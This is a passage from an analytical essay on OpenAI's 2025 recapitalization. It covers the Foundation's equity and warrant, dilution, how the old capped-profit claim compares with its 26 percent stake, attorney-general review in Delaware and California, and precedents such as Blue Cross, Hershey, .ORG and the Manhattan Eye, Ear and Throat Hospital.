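The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares at a set price. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that it will receive more shares the further the price exceeds the set price. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers.

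For example, if the share price was $1 at closing, such a warrant might cover 100 shares at $10 each. If the price is $9 after 15 years, the Foundation would get nothing. If it is $12.50, the warrant would be worth $2.50 a share, or $250 in all, which equals 20 shares if the company settles in stock. If it is $20, the warrant would be worth $1,000, or 50 shares.

A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. Taylor described the trigger as "a valuation milestone", but the terms refer to the share price, which rises more slowly than the company's valuation when the company keeps selling new shares. According to OpenAI's description, the price that counts is the one at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation might get nothing if the price peaked in the eighth year and then fell.

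The warrant gives back a little of what the nonprofit lost, since it pays out only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. At the end of that year, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. Those rights are probably the warrant, which would have made up about 16 percent of the Foundation's assets, although its value depends on an estimate of the share price in 2040.

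The filing also shows that the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, even though it controlled one of the most valuable private companies in the world. An appraiser could therefore have learned little from its earlier accounts.

### Dilution since closing

The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI falls when the company sells new shares to others. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain calculates that if the whole amount bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26 percent to 22.3 percent, and the smaller stake was worth about $190 billion.

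This kind of dilution doesn't necessarily make the Foundation poorer. Investors valued the company at $730 billion before the new money came in, and 26 percent of that is also $190 billion. The Foundation ended up with a smaller share of a company that had $122 billion more in cash. The Foundation loses value only if the company sells shares for less than they are worth, or gives them to employees whose work is worth less than the shares.

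OpenAI's valuation had risen to $1.25 trillion by November 2026, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), which covered the first part of a new funding round. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the company was seeking $20 billion in total and had extended the round, which was still open on 2 December. At that valuation, a 22.3 percent stake would be worth about $280 billion, and completing the round would reduce the stake to about 21.9 percent. These estimates leave out shares that OpenAI issued for other purposes, such as pay and acquisitions. They also imply that the share price has slightly more than doubled since closing, so it would have to rise nearly fivefold again before the warrant paid anything.

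The Foundation could not quickly sell its $280 billion stake for that amount in cash. Selling even a tenth of it would mean finding buyers for more shares than OpenAI was struggling to sell in its own round. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware court accepted that a large block of shares can be worth less to a charity than its market price suggests, and the same reasoning applies here.

A government stake in OpenAI could also reduce the Foundation's stake. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't clarified whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5 percent is worth $62.5 billion. The Foundation would bear about $14 billion of that cost if the company issued new shares, and all of it if the shares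 came from the Foundation.

### The old claim compared with 26 percent

In a simple model of the exchange, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all of the company's value above a combined cap for investors and employees, and received a stake worth 26 percent of the total value. In its January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, the court put the 2019 cap "north of $250 billion". With a cap of $250 billion, the old claim equals the total value minus $250 billion. The old claim and the new stake are equal when 74 percent of the total value is $250 billion, so at a total value of about $338 billion. With a cap of $1 trillion, they are equal at about $1.35 trillion.

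| Total value of the company | Old claim, $250 billion cap | Old claim, $1 trillion cap | 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $0 | $88 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $1 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
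| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Assuming the 2019 cap, the nonprofit seems to have accepted about half of what its claim was worth at closing, and the gap has grown since. With the higher cap, it made a good trade and would still be slightly ahead at OpenAI's valuation in late 2026. Later changes to the cap therefore affect the result more than almost anything else in the calculation.

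Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI show how those changes worked. According to the court order, Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019 and up to $12 billion on the $2 billion it added in 2021. For the $10 billion it invested in 2023, the cap began at $60 billion and rose by 20 percent a year from January 2025. If that increase compounded and Microsoft took no money out, this cap alone would pass $1 trillion in about 2040. The nonprofit would then be entitled only to profits above a cap that might grow faster than OpenAI's profits. A cap of $1 trillion is therefore a reasonable guess for the structure that existed by 2025, while $250 billion describes the one the nonprofit agreed to in 2019.

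The model also treats the company's total value as money its owners have already received. The cap applies to actual payouts, whereas a market valuation estimates future payouts that are uncertain and mostly far off. A company valued at $500 billion may have paid its investors nothing, so they would be no closer to their caps and the nonprofit would have no residual to collect. The old claim was also paid last, so discounting reduces its value more than that of ordinary shares. But the residual had some value even when the company was valued below the cap, because the company might turn out to be worth many times more.

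The model understates the nonprofit's old claim because it ignores the nonprofit's own capped stake, which would have paid it something before the caps were full. It also ignores the warrant, which has the opposite effect on the comparison because it understates the new holding when the company is worth several trillion dollars.

To add uncertainty to the earlier example of a $10 trillion success, suppose OpenAI will be worth $10 trillion, $1 trillion or nothing, with probabilities that give an expected value of $500 billion, and investors' caps total $1 trillion. The nonprofit's 26 percent is then worth $130 billion, whatever the probabilities are. Its old claim pays $9 trillion in the best outcome and nothing otherwise, so it is worth more than $130 billion if the best outcome has a probability above about 1.4 percent. The warrant would raise that threshold somewhat. OpenAI's leaders have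 often talked about AGI as if the chance of such wealth were much higher than 1.4 percent. If they believed this in 2025, they should have thought the old claim very valuable.

### Could the capped structure have raised the money?

OpenAI argues that the nonprofit's old claim would never have been worth what these calculations suggest, because a company with capped profits could not have paid for the computing power it needed. OpenAI told California's attorney general in a May 2025 letter that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that the money it did raise was conditional on changing it. It also wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Google was planning to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025, and Meta up to $65 billion. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told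 CalMatters that OpenAI's nonprofit form had made it difficult to raise capital and pay employees in equity.

If this is right, the table is wrong to apply both claims to a company of the same size, because the capped company would have been smaller. At closing, the nonprofit's shares were worth $130 billion. With a $250 billion cap, the old claim would have been worth that much only if the capped company was worth $380 billion. So the nonprofit gained from the exchange if keeping the caps would have reduced OpenAI's value by more than 24 percent. At the late 2026 valuation, the shares are worth about $280 billion, and the capped company would have to be worth $530 billion for the old claim to match them. That is 58 percent below OpenAI's actual valuation, so at least under the 2019 cap, the reply now depends on the caps causing a much larger loss of value than it did at closing.

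New investors would also have been paid up to their own caps before the nonprofit received any residual. If those who put in $122 billion in March 2026 had accepted a limit of ten times their investment, they would have been entitled to $1.22 trillion. Adding that to the original $250 billion gives a total of $1.47 trillion and moves the crossing point to almost $2 trillion.

Still, the reply doesn't show that the nonprofit had to give up the residual altogether. OpenAI had raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft under caps, and the rising limit on the 2023 investment shows that investors and the nonprofit could agree on looser ones. Investors who say they will not invest under a cap are also negotiating, so a reviewer would want to see what they were offered, whether a cap of 20 or 50 times their investment would have satisfied them, and whether the nonprofit could have kept, say, half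 of all profits above a few trillion dollars.

In September 2025, OpenAI was offering the nonprofit a stake of $100 billion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that, for giving up the profit caps, the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between the company's $500 billion valuation and what it would be worth with the caps in place. If the capped company would have been worth $300 billion, for example, the minimum payment would be $200 billion.

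This is too much to require as a legal minimum. It would give the nonprofit all the value the change created, so investors would have no reason to agree. Under *Oberly*, a price only has to beat the charity's next best alternative. But OpenAI's nonprofit, unlike the Kirby foundation, could refuse to deal, so it had the bargaining power to demand much of the gain even if no court would have required it to. Public Citizen was therefore right to ask for the valuation of the company with its caps still in place. Without that valuation, nobody outside the negotiations can work out how the two sides divided the gain.

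The exchange probably left the nonprofit better off if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary success, and much worse off if it becomes worth many trillions. The nonprofit can also spend some of its new wealth now, while the residual might have paid nothing for decades, and that is a real advantage for a charity that expects AGI soon. But OpenAI adopted the cap for the case in which AGI produces wealth on a scale no company has matched, and Not For Private Gain notes that the cap would have limited investors' influence in that case. An investor may treat a small chance of $9 trillion as a speculative extra, but for a charity meant to spread the benefits of AGI, that chance was arguably the main reason to hold the claim.

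### Blue Cross of California and the earlier health plans

Blue Cross of California is the closest precedent for a low opening price. In 1993 this nonprofit insurer moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, which later tried to buy CareFirst, and sold a minority of the subsidiary's shares to the public. The nonprofit had exchanged a business for shares, as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2019, so on paper it had lost nothing and owed nothing.

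Blue Cross at first offered a small sum to charity. State officials and consumer groups pressed for the full value of the business, and in 1996 the proceeds went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The foundations received more than $3 billion in stock, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has cited the case as a precedent for moving OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent nonprofit.

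The Blue Cross precedent is a stronger guide to independence than to price. WellPoint's shares already traded on a stock exchange, so officials could start from a market value, and outside investors had bought only a minority of the company. Most of OpenAI's money came from outside investors who had their own claims on its profits, so the nonprofit could not reasonably have expected the whole company. On independence, the Blue Cross money went to foundations with their own boards, which could sell WellPoint shares without worrying about the effect on the company, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company whose shares they would sell.

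Blue Cross also shows how much value a first offer can leave out when the charity's own managers make it. Critics of the early health plan conversions often point to PacifiCare and Health Net, two California plans that became for-profit companies before regulators had much experience with such deals. In both cases, charities received far less than the businesses soon proved to be worth, and much of the later gain went to the new owners.

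A charity can reduce this risk by taking payment in shares. Suppose an appraiser values a health plan at $100 million and the market values it at $400 million two years later. A charity that took cash has lost $300 million, while one that took all the shares has lost nothing. OpenAI's Foundation has this protection for the 26 percent it received, and its stake has more than doubled in value since closing. But payment in shares does not correct a percentage that was too low. Each percentage point of OpenAI that the nonprofit did not get was worth $5 billion in October 2025 and would have been worth about $10.7 billion by late 2026, after dilution.

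## How attorneys general review a conversion

When a charity's board accepts too little for its business, the state attorney general is usually the only outsider with a clear right to object. English law made the Crown responsible for protecting property given to charity, and American states passed that responsibility to their attorneys general. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to go to court themselves, so the attorney general represents them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and the official legally responsible for representing them is Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by that state's voters.

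Attorneys general have drastic powers on paper. California's can sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes, as Public Citizen pointed out in a letter to him. Delaware's can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. Public Citizen wanted the two states to use their authority to move OpenAI's charitable assets to a new charity unconnected to the company. More often, an attorney general asks a judge to halt a deal or remove directors, or settles for conditions on the deal.

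It is less clear which state is in charge of a Delaware charity that works in California. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits and labor groups argued that California could act because OpenAI had its headquarters there, had built up its assets there and had little contact with Delaware. OpenAI's lawyers noted the dispute over California's authority but declined to argue it while cooperating with both states. No court has settled the question in OpenAI's case.

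### Notice for most charities, consent for hospitals

California's rule for charities in general is weaker than its rule for hospitals. Under *Corporations Code section 5913*, a charity must give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General*, in the California Code of Regulations, currently sets the threshold at 75 percent of the assets' value and forbids a charity to split one deal into several to stay below it. The attorney general can waive the notice. After 20 days the charity can complete the deal, so an attorney general who objects has to go to court.

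Under section 5914 of the California Corporations Code, a nonprofit that runs a health facility needs the attorney general's written consent to transfer a material amount of its assets, or control over them, to a for-profit company. The attorney general must hold at least one public meeting and decide within 90 days, or 135 with an extension. The attorney general considers factors including whether the terms are fair to the nonprofit, whether the price is the market value and whether the parties have manipulated that value. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

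Delaware has no general notice rule like section 5913. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI "in reaction to news" of the planned conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

| | California, most charities | California, hospitals | Delaware, in OpenAI's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal, the charity must | Give 20 days' notice | Obtain written consent | Do nothing under a general notice rule |
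| Deals covered | At least 75 percent of the assets | A material amount of the assets, or control of them | Any deal that endangers charitable assets |
| Public meeting | Not required | Required before a decision | Not required |
| If the attorney general objects | The state must sue | The deal cannot go ahead | The state must sue |

If California had treated AI labs like hospitals, OpenAI would almost certainly have needed the attorney general's consent in 2019, when its nonprofit moved its technology and staff into a for-profit partnership. The nonprofit's control of that partnership would not have exempted the move, because the hospital rules exempt some transfers to an affiliate only in the section on transfers between nonprofits. OpenAI would probably have needed consent again in 2025, because the nonprofit exchanged its stake in the old company for shares in a new one.

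The hospital procedure also limits the state, because the attorney general has at most 135 days from receiving the notice. Delaware spent more than a year on its OpenAI review. An official who needs longer than the limit has to start before the formal notice arrives, as both states did with OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI notify California in 2019?

Section 5913 describes advance notice, but in May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers cited only one report of the 2019 change, an annual registration renewal from November 2020.

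OpenAI most likely gave no advance notice of the transfer, though a notice may exist that nobody has mentioned. OpenAI was trying to show that the state had known about the transfer, and an advance notice would have been much better evidence than a renewal form.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. The hospital rules expressly cover nonprofits incorporated in other states, while the notice requirement in section 5913 refers only to "a corporation". OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit, could argue that the legislature would have named out-of-state nonprofits in section 5913 if it had meant to include them. The coalition could reply that the attorney general supervises charitable assets in California wherever the charity is incorporated. Applying the 75 percent test would also require valuing the assets that stayed in the nonprofit.

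Notice in 2019 might not have changed the outcome. In its own petition, the coalition calls the resulting structure "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board kept control. Still, an official with 20 days' notice could have asked for the independent valuation and checked the nonprofit's starting stake.

The timing was tight in 2025 too. OpenAI first notified California on 10 October, and the deal closed 18 days later. If section 5913 applied, the notice was two days too short unless the attorney general waived the requirement. The short notice mattered little, because his office had already been studying the restructuring for well over a year.

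### Attempts to write a law for AI nonprofits

In March 2025, California legislator Diane Papan tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring with a bill, AB 501. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) describes the bill as covering "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period. It would have barred them from converting into companies or selling assets worth more than $100 million in total.

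AB 501 would originally have blocked any conversion, even one on excellent terms. The bill kept that form for less than two weeks. On 3 April Papan replaced the whole text with provisions about aircraft liens, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI's For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). The bill changed subject again before the governor signed it on 27 September 2026. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 501*, raises the penalty for filing false liens from $5,000 to $15,000 and has nothing to do with nonprofits.

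The *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026), a more ambitious proposal from outside the legislature, asked voters to create a seven-member state board to oversee research charities that had converted. It would have counted a charity's power to appoint a company's directors as a charitable asset in itself and given agreements with the attorney general the force of law. Its definition of a conversion included deals in which the nonprofit keeps control, so OpenAI could not have avoided the measure by arguing that nothing had been sold.

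Ramarao's measure also had a strict test of independence for the nonprofit's directors. Anyone who sat on the company's board, or had in the past three years, would have failed it. Of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors in late 2026, only Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could have passed.

The campaign needed 546,651 signatures to reach the ballot, according to the California Secretary of State. At the state's 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature (Ballotpedia, 2025), that would cost about $8.2 million. The campaign publicly asked Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people for money. It did not file enough signatures, and the measure failed on 14 August 2026, according to Hackeling's notice to county officials (*Initiative*, 2026).

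### The review from 2024 to 2025

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described an investigation lasting a year and a half. That would put its start in the spring of 2024, months before Reuters reported the plan to restructure.

A letter dated 6 December 2024 made California's questions to OpenAI public. In it, deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin reminded OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose. He asked the company to provide its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and an explanation of how it would transfer them by 8 January, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Attorney General Bonta's office would not tell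 reporters whether OpenAI had replied.

Meta also urged Bonta on 12 December to stop the conversion, arguing that other startups would start as charities for the tax benefits and convert once they became profitable. Meta had an interest in slowing a rival, but that does not affect whether its tax argument is sound.

Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis. The two firms supported Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

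The coalition of about 60 organisations petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025 to sue, halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the petition as a formal step that would oblige the state to respond.

In an open letter later that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) asked both attorneys general to keep AGI under the charity's control. Fortune reported that more than 30 people signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

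Both campaigns thought the December 2024 plan was bad, but they proposed different remedies. An independent foundation with a large endowment, like those that came out of the Blue Cross conversion, can spend its money without worrying about the company, but it cannot stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. A nonprofit that controls the lab can stop a release, though its directors have to stay close to the business. An independent board could in principle hold both the control rights and the money, but neither state required that.

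On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered the coalition's petition. Because the plan had changed, they could say that the coalition was attacking a restructuring "that is not being contemplated".

The lawyers denied that the nonprofit had lost value or control. They also argued that a charity may let employees and investors profit from a company it controls, and pointed to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the argument that a charity may own a business, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's outside investors were getting a reasonable share. The claim that the nonprofit received fair value in 2019 depends on a valuation that OpenAI has not published.

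The reply also drew on people with experience in California philanthropy. OpenAI had appointed Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, to a commission advising on the nonprofit's work. The endowment's money came from the Blue Cross conversion.

Not For Private Gain (2025) called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" and asked for details. The two states' attorneys general then negotiated those details for more than five months before agreeing in late October not to object.

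### What officials changed and what they accepted

The biggest change was that the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI credited its talks with the two attorneys general and with civic leaders, and Jennings's office says the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the two states. The two sides of a negotiation rarely give the same account, so this is good evidence that the officials influenced the decision.

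The attorneys general may not have been the only cause of OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep some control with the nonprofit before it announced the change.

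The safety terms are easier to attribute to the states, because both made them conditions of not objecting to the conversion. A lawyer in Jennings's office also described the company's adoption of the OpenAI Charter as one of the key concessions the state won. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions.

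The officials' effect on price is much harder to determine. Reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of OpenAI depending on the valuation used. The nonprofit received 26 percent, worth $130 billion. Much of that increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation. At the later valuation of $500 billion, the earlier percentages would have been worth about $45 billion to $95 billion, so the larger share added between $35 billion and $85 billion.

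Delaware's advisers may have won some of that increase. Musk's $97.4 billion bid in February may have made a $30 billion offer impossible to defend, and the nonprofit's own directors may have bargained harder than outsiders know. Dated drafts of the offer would show which of these mattered.

| Issue | December 2024 plan | Final deal | The officials' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | No special power for the nonprofit | The nonprofit appoints them all | Probably large; other pressures existed |
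| Safety decisions | Mission balanced against profit at best | Mission only; the nonprofit can halt releases | Clear, because these were conditions |
| Nonprofit's stake | 9 to 19 percent, as reported | 26 percent and a warrant | Uncertain |
| Profits above the caps | Not mentioned | The nonprofit's claim ends | Accepted |
| Governing AGI once it exists | Not mentioned | No special right for the nonprofit | Accepted |
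| Overlapping boards | Not settled | Nearly the same people, with two exceptions required within a year | Mostly accepted |
| Moving the assets to an independent charity | No | No | Declined to require it |

Judging the result against the December plan also favors the attorneys general, because a company that expects to negotiate can open with a proposal it is willing to abandon, and officials can then take credit for the change. The attorneys general prevented a much worse outcome for the charity, but they did not preserve what it had before 2025.

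### Staff and money

Few states could repeat this review. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), a survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff working on charities in the state offices that responded. Roughly three in ten offices had less than one full-time post. The United States has well over a million charities, or about 3,000 for each of those employees.

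The survey is a decade old, and a headcount doesn't measure skill or willingness to sue, but the OpenAI review is consistent with its findings. Delaware put a consumer protection official in charge of the talks and hired outside lawyers and bankers to support him. A spokesperson for Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer that intervention at this level "does not happen often" and usually concerns hospitals.

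A small office can sensibly hire experts for an exceptional case, but it first has to learn that the case exists. Jennings learned of OpenAI's plan from the news, and a smaller lab could restructure without attracting reporters. The office also has to pay the experts. California's hospital law solves this by charging the nonprofit, and the MOU takes the same approach to future changes to the Foundation's rights, letting the state hire experts at OpenAI's expense.

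### Hershey: when blocking a sale costs the charity

An attorney general can also harm a charity by intervening. The Milton Hershey School Trust in Pennsylvania supports a boarding school for poor children. In 2002 the trust held about 31 percent of the shares and 77 percent of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company. The trustees wanted to sell to make the school's wealth less dependent on one business. Workers and residents of the town feared that a buyer would close the factories.

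Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the court that supervises charitable trusts to stop the sale. In September a judge granted a preliminary injunction. Within two weeks the trustees dropped the sale and turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley.

Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured the cost in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). They used an event study, a method that isolates the effect of a piece of news on a share price:

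1. They estimated how Hershey's shares normally moved with the wider market.
2. They used that relationship to predict how the shares would have moved without the news.
3. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the effect of the news.

The shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale and fell to $65 after it was cancelled. After adjusting for market movements, Klick and Sitkoff found a gain of more than 25 percent on the announcement and a loss of nearly 12 percent on the cancellation. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust lost roughly $850 million of that, consistent with its 31 percent holding.

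The estimate assumes the trust would have received what investors expected, but a sale might have closed at a different price or fallen through. It also leaves out any benefit to the town. But the trust's main beneficiaries were the children, and on these figures they bore a heavy cost to protect other people's jobs. Fisher's supporters could answer that Milton Hershey had built the school, the company and the town together. That reasonably describes what he wanted, but it is a weak reason for the school to hold a risky portfolio.

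Nobody could run the same study on OpenAI because its shares do not trade on an exchange. The Hershey trust did not need to control a chocolate company to educate children, but OpenAI's nonprofit can argue that it pursues its mission by controlling the lab. An attorney general who makes the nonprofit keep control may therefore reduce its wealth and still serve its beneficiaries. Any such loss is worth estimating, but neither state has published an estimate.

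### The .ORG registry: pressure on a third party

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the registry that runs the .org domain to the investment firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. The registry, also a nonprofit, would have become a for-profit company. Many charities that use .org addresses objected, fearing higher prices and less protection from censorship.

The sale needed the consent of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, under its contract with the registry. ICANN is a California public benefit corporation, so the state's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had influence over the deal even though the seller was based elsewhere. His office asked ICANN for documents in January 2020. On 15 April he urged its board to reject the sale and warned that his office would take further action if necessary. The board withheld its consent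 on 30 April.

The order of events suggests that Becerra's letter helped, but it doesn't prove that the letter was decisive. ICANN had already faced months of protest, and its board gave its own reasons, including the registry's loss of nonprofit status and the $360 million of debt the registry would have taken on in the deal.

Becerra's influence came from his authority over ICANN, whose refusal was enough to end the sale. He did not block the sale by order and never had to win a case. The same approach would be less useful against a lab that needs no outside body's consent, though a large investor or a licensing partner might sometimes be in ICANN's position.

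### The case for and against a negotiated settlement

Attorneys general are politicians in most states, and their voters are not the charity's beneficiaries. Fisher's position was popular with voters and expensive for the school, though his candidacy doesn't prove that he acted for votes. A milder example is OpenAI's promise to stay in California, one of the concessions Bonta announced in his statement. Staying helps the state's economy and makes supervision easier, but it is hard to see what the rest of humanity gains. If OpenAI gave up something in the talks to satisfy that demand, the charity may have lost out so that Californians could benefit.

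The officials also negotiated in private. They held no public meeting like the one California requires for a hospital, and they have not published the valuations they relied on. The coalition had asked for an independent charity, and its members learned the result when everyone else did. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that the final structure contained "a bazillion conflicts of interest". If the officials had heard that objection in public, they would at least have had to explain why they accepted nearly identical boards.

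A good argument for settling is that OpenAI could agree to terms whether or not the law entitled the states to demand them. A judge who found a breach of duty could have halted the recapitalization or ordered a remedy for the breach, but would have been much less likely to design a safety committee with power over model releases or require company executives to meet the state's lawyers every quarter.

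The attorneys general also faced a real risk of losing if they sued. OpenAI's lawyers had held back their arguments about California's authority, and in *Oberly v. Kirby* Delaware's attorney general had failed to persuade the court that a deal approved entirely by conflicted directors was unfair. If the attorneys general had lost, the nonprofit would have received only what OpenAI chose to give it.

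The states had more bargaining power than their legal position suggests. OpenAI had told California that its recent investments depended on changing its structure soon, so delay put money at risk. The attorneys general could use that pressure without proving anything in court. The same pressure is a reason to be wary of private settlements, since a company in a hurry may agree to whatever an official asks for, including terms that do nothing for the charity.

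Settlement also leaves legal questions open for later cases. Because no judge ruled, the next AI charity that restructures will not know whether section 5913 covers a Delaware corporation, or whether a nonprofit may exchange an uncapped claim on profits for ordinary shares, and its lawyers can make OpenAI's arguments again.

The states could have been more open and still negotiated. California's attorneys general hold public meetings on hospital deals and also attach negotiated conditions to them. Bonta and Jennings could have invited comments on the main terms before agreeing to them. They could still release the range of values their advisers considered fair, with trade secrets removed.

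## When courts must approve a sale or are asked to undo one

No judge reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization before it closed. A New York charity making a similar deal would have needed prior approval from a judge or, under current law, the attorney general. The timing of a court's involvement affects who has to prove what and how much the judge can still change.

A charity that needs a judge's approval before closing has to show that the deal should be approved, and it keeps its assets if the judge refuses. When an attorney general sues to stop a deal, as Pennsylvania's did over Hershey, the state normally has to make the case against it, although conflicted directors may have to prove that the terms were fair. After closing, a judge who finds a breach also has to consider investors who have since bought shares. Any remedy is then more likely to give the charity money or stock than to restore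 what it had.

### New York's two-part test

When a New York charity seeks to dispose of all or substantially all of its assets, a judge may authorise the deal under *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 511* (Public.Law) if its terms are "fair and reasonable to the corporation" and it will promote the corporation's purposes. The judge can also set terms and must direct what happens to the proceeds.

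Under the two-part test, judges assess the terms as of the date of the contract and the effect on the charity's purposes as of the hearing. A price that was fair at signing therefore stays fair even if the business later rises in value. But if a better way to serve the mission appears before the hearing, the charity has to address it.

The statute covers an "exchange" as well as a sale. OpenAI's defence was that the nonprofit was only exchanging its equity, which was its principal asset. In New York, that defence would probably have put the recapitalization under section 511.

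### The Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital

In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), Justice Fried refused to let a well-known teaching hospital sell its buildings and close. Few judges had applied the test to a deal that would change a charity's mission before then.

In October 1998 a group of the hospital's doctors wrote to the board about mismanagement and asked for an independent review. The board's president, Lindsay Herkness, wanted a senior surgeon to get the letter withdrawn. When the surgeon refused, Herkness replied that he would sell the hospital if the doctors gave him a hard time. Herkness testified that he did not recall saying anything about a sale.

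In January 1999 Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center offered to buy the hospital's site, and on 22 February the board voted to sell. In May it accepted $41 million from Sloan Kettering and a property developer, although its appraiser had valued the site at $46 million to $55 million. The appraiser had also advised allowing about a year to find a buyer. Sloan Kettering planned a breast cancer centre in one building, and the developer planned apartments on the rest. The board planned to use the proceeds mainly for outpatient clinics in poorer parts of the city.

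The board argued that it had little choice. Draft budgets for 1999 forecast losses of between $3.4 million and $6.4 million, and specialist hospitals everywhere were losing inpatients. The hospital's investment bank, Shattuck Hammond, advised that the hospital could not survive alone and that its business was worth nothing but its land was worth a great deal. The bank received a $100,000 retainer and would earn another 1 percent if a deal closed, or about $410,000 on a $41 million sale. At least two directors did not know that the larger fee depended on a deal. Fried faulted the arrangement because nobody could be confident the bank's advice was disinterested, though he did not find that the fee had distorted it.

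Evidence from thirteen days of hearings contradicted much of the board's case. Two hospital groups had offered to keep the hospital open, so its business had some value. Continuum Health Partners would have covered all the hospital's losses for five years and invested up to $15 million. Lenox Hill Hospital would have put in at least $3 million a year for ten years. Shattuck Hammond's director told the board about Continuum's investment but not about its guarantee against losses. He also pulled out of a meeting with Continuum when he learned that the attorney general's staff would be there.

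The judge was also sceptical about the financial emergency. The board had used $9.4 million of its cash reserves to help pay off debt that cost less than 5 percent a year, without working out how much investment income it would lose. He concluded that Sloan Kettering's offer, not the budgets, had led to the sale.

The hospital claimed that the clinics would return it to its original mission of serving the poor, and that they counted as a "hospital" under state law. Fried called the second argument "sophistry". The board had not studied the clinics before it decided to sell. It hired consultants only after state health officials asked for a business plan, and asked the consultants to support the plan rather than test it.

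The judge rejected the sale on both parts of the test. The price for the land may have been fair, but the board had ignored the value of the working hospital and its name. On the second part, he held that abandoning a charity's central mission should be "a carefully chosen option of last resort". This board had decided to sell before it found a purpose for the money. The hospital then had to consider about half a dozen other offers, according to Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH’s charitable mission* (2000).

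The judge required a serious attempt to save the hospital's mission before giving it up. He did not find that the hospital could survive, and the rival offers were untested promises from organisations that would have gained control of valuable land. The decision is a trial judge's reading of a New York statute, so it does not bind courts in Delaware or California.

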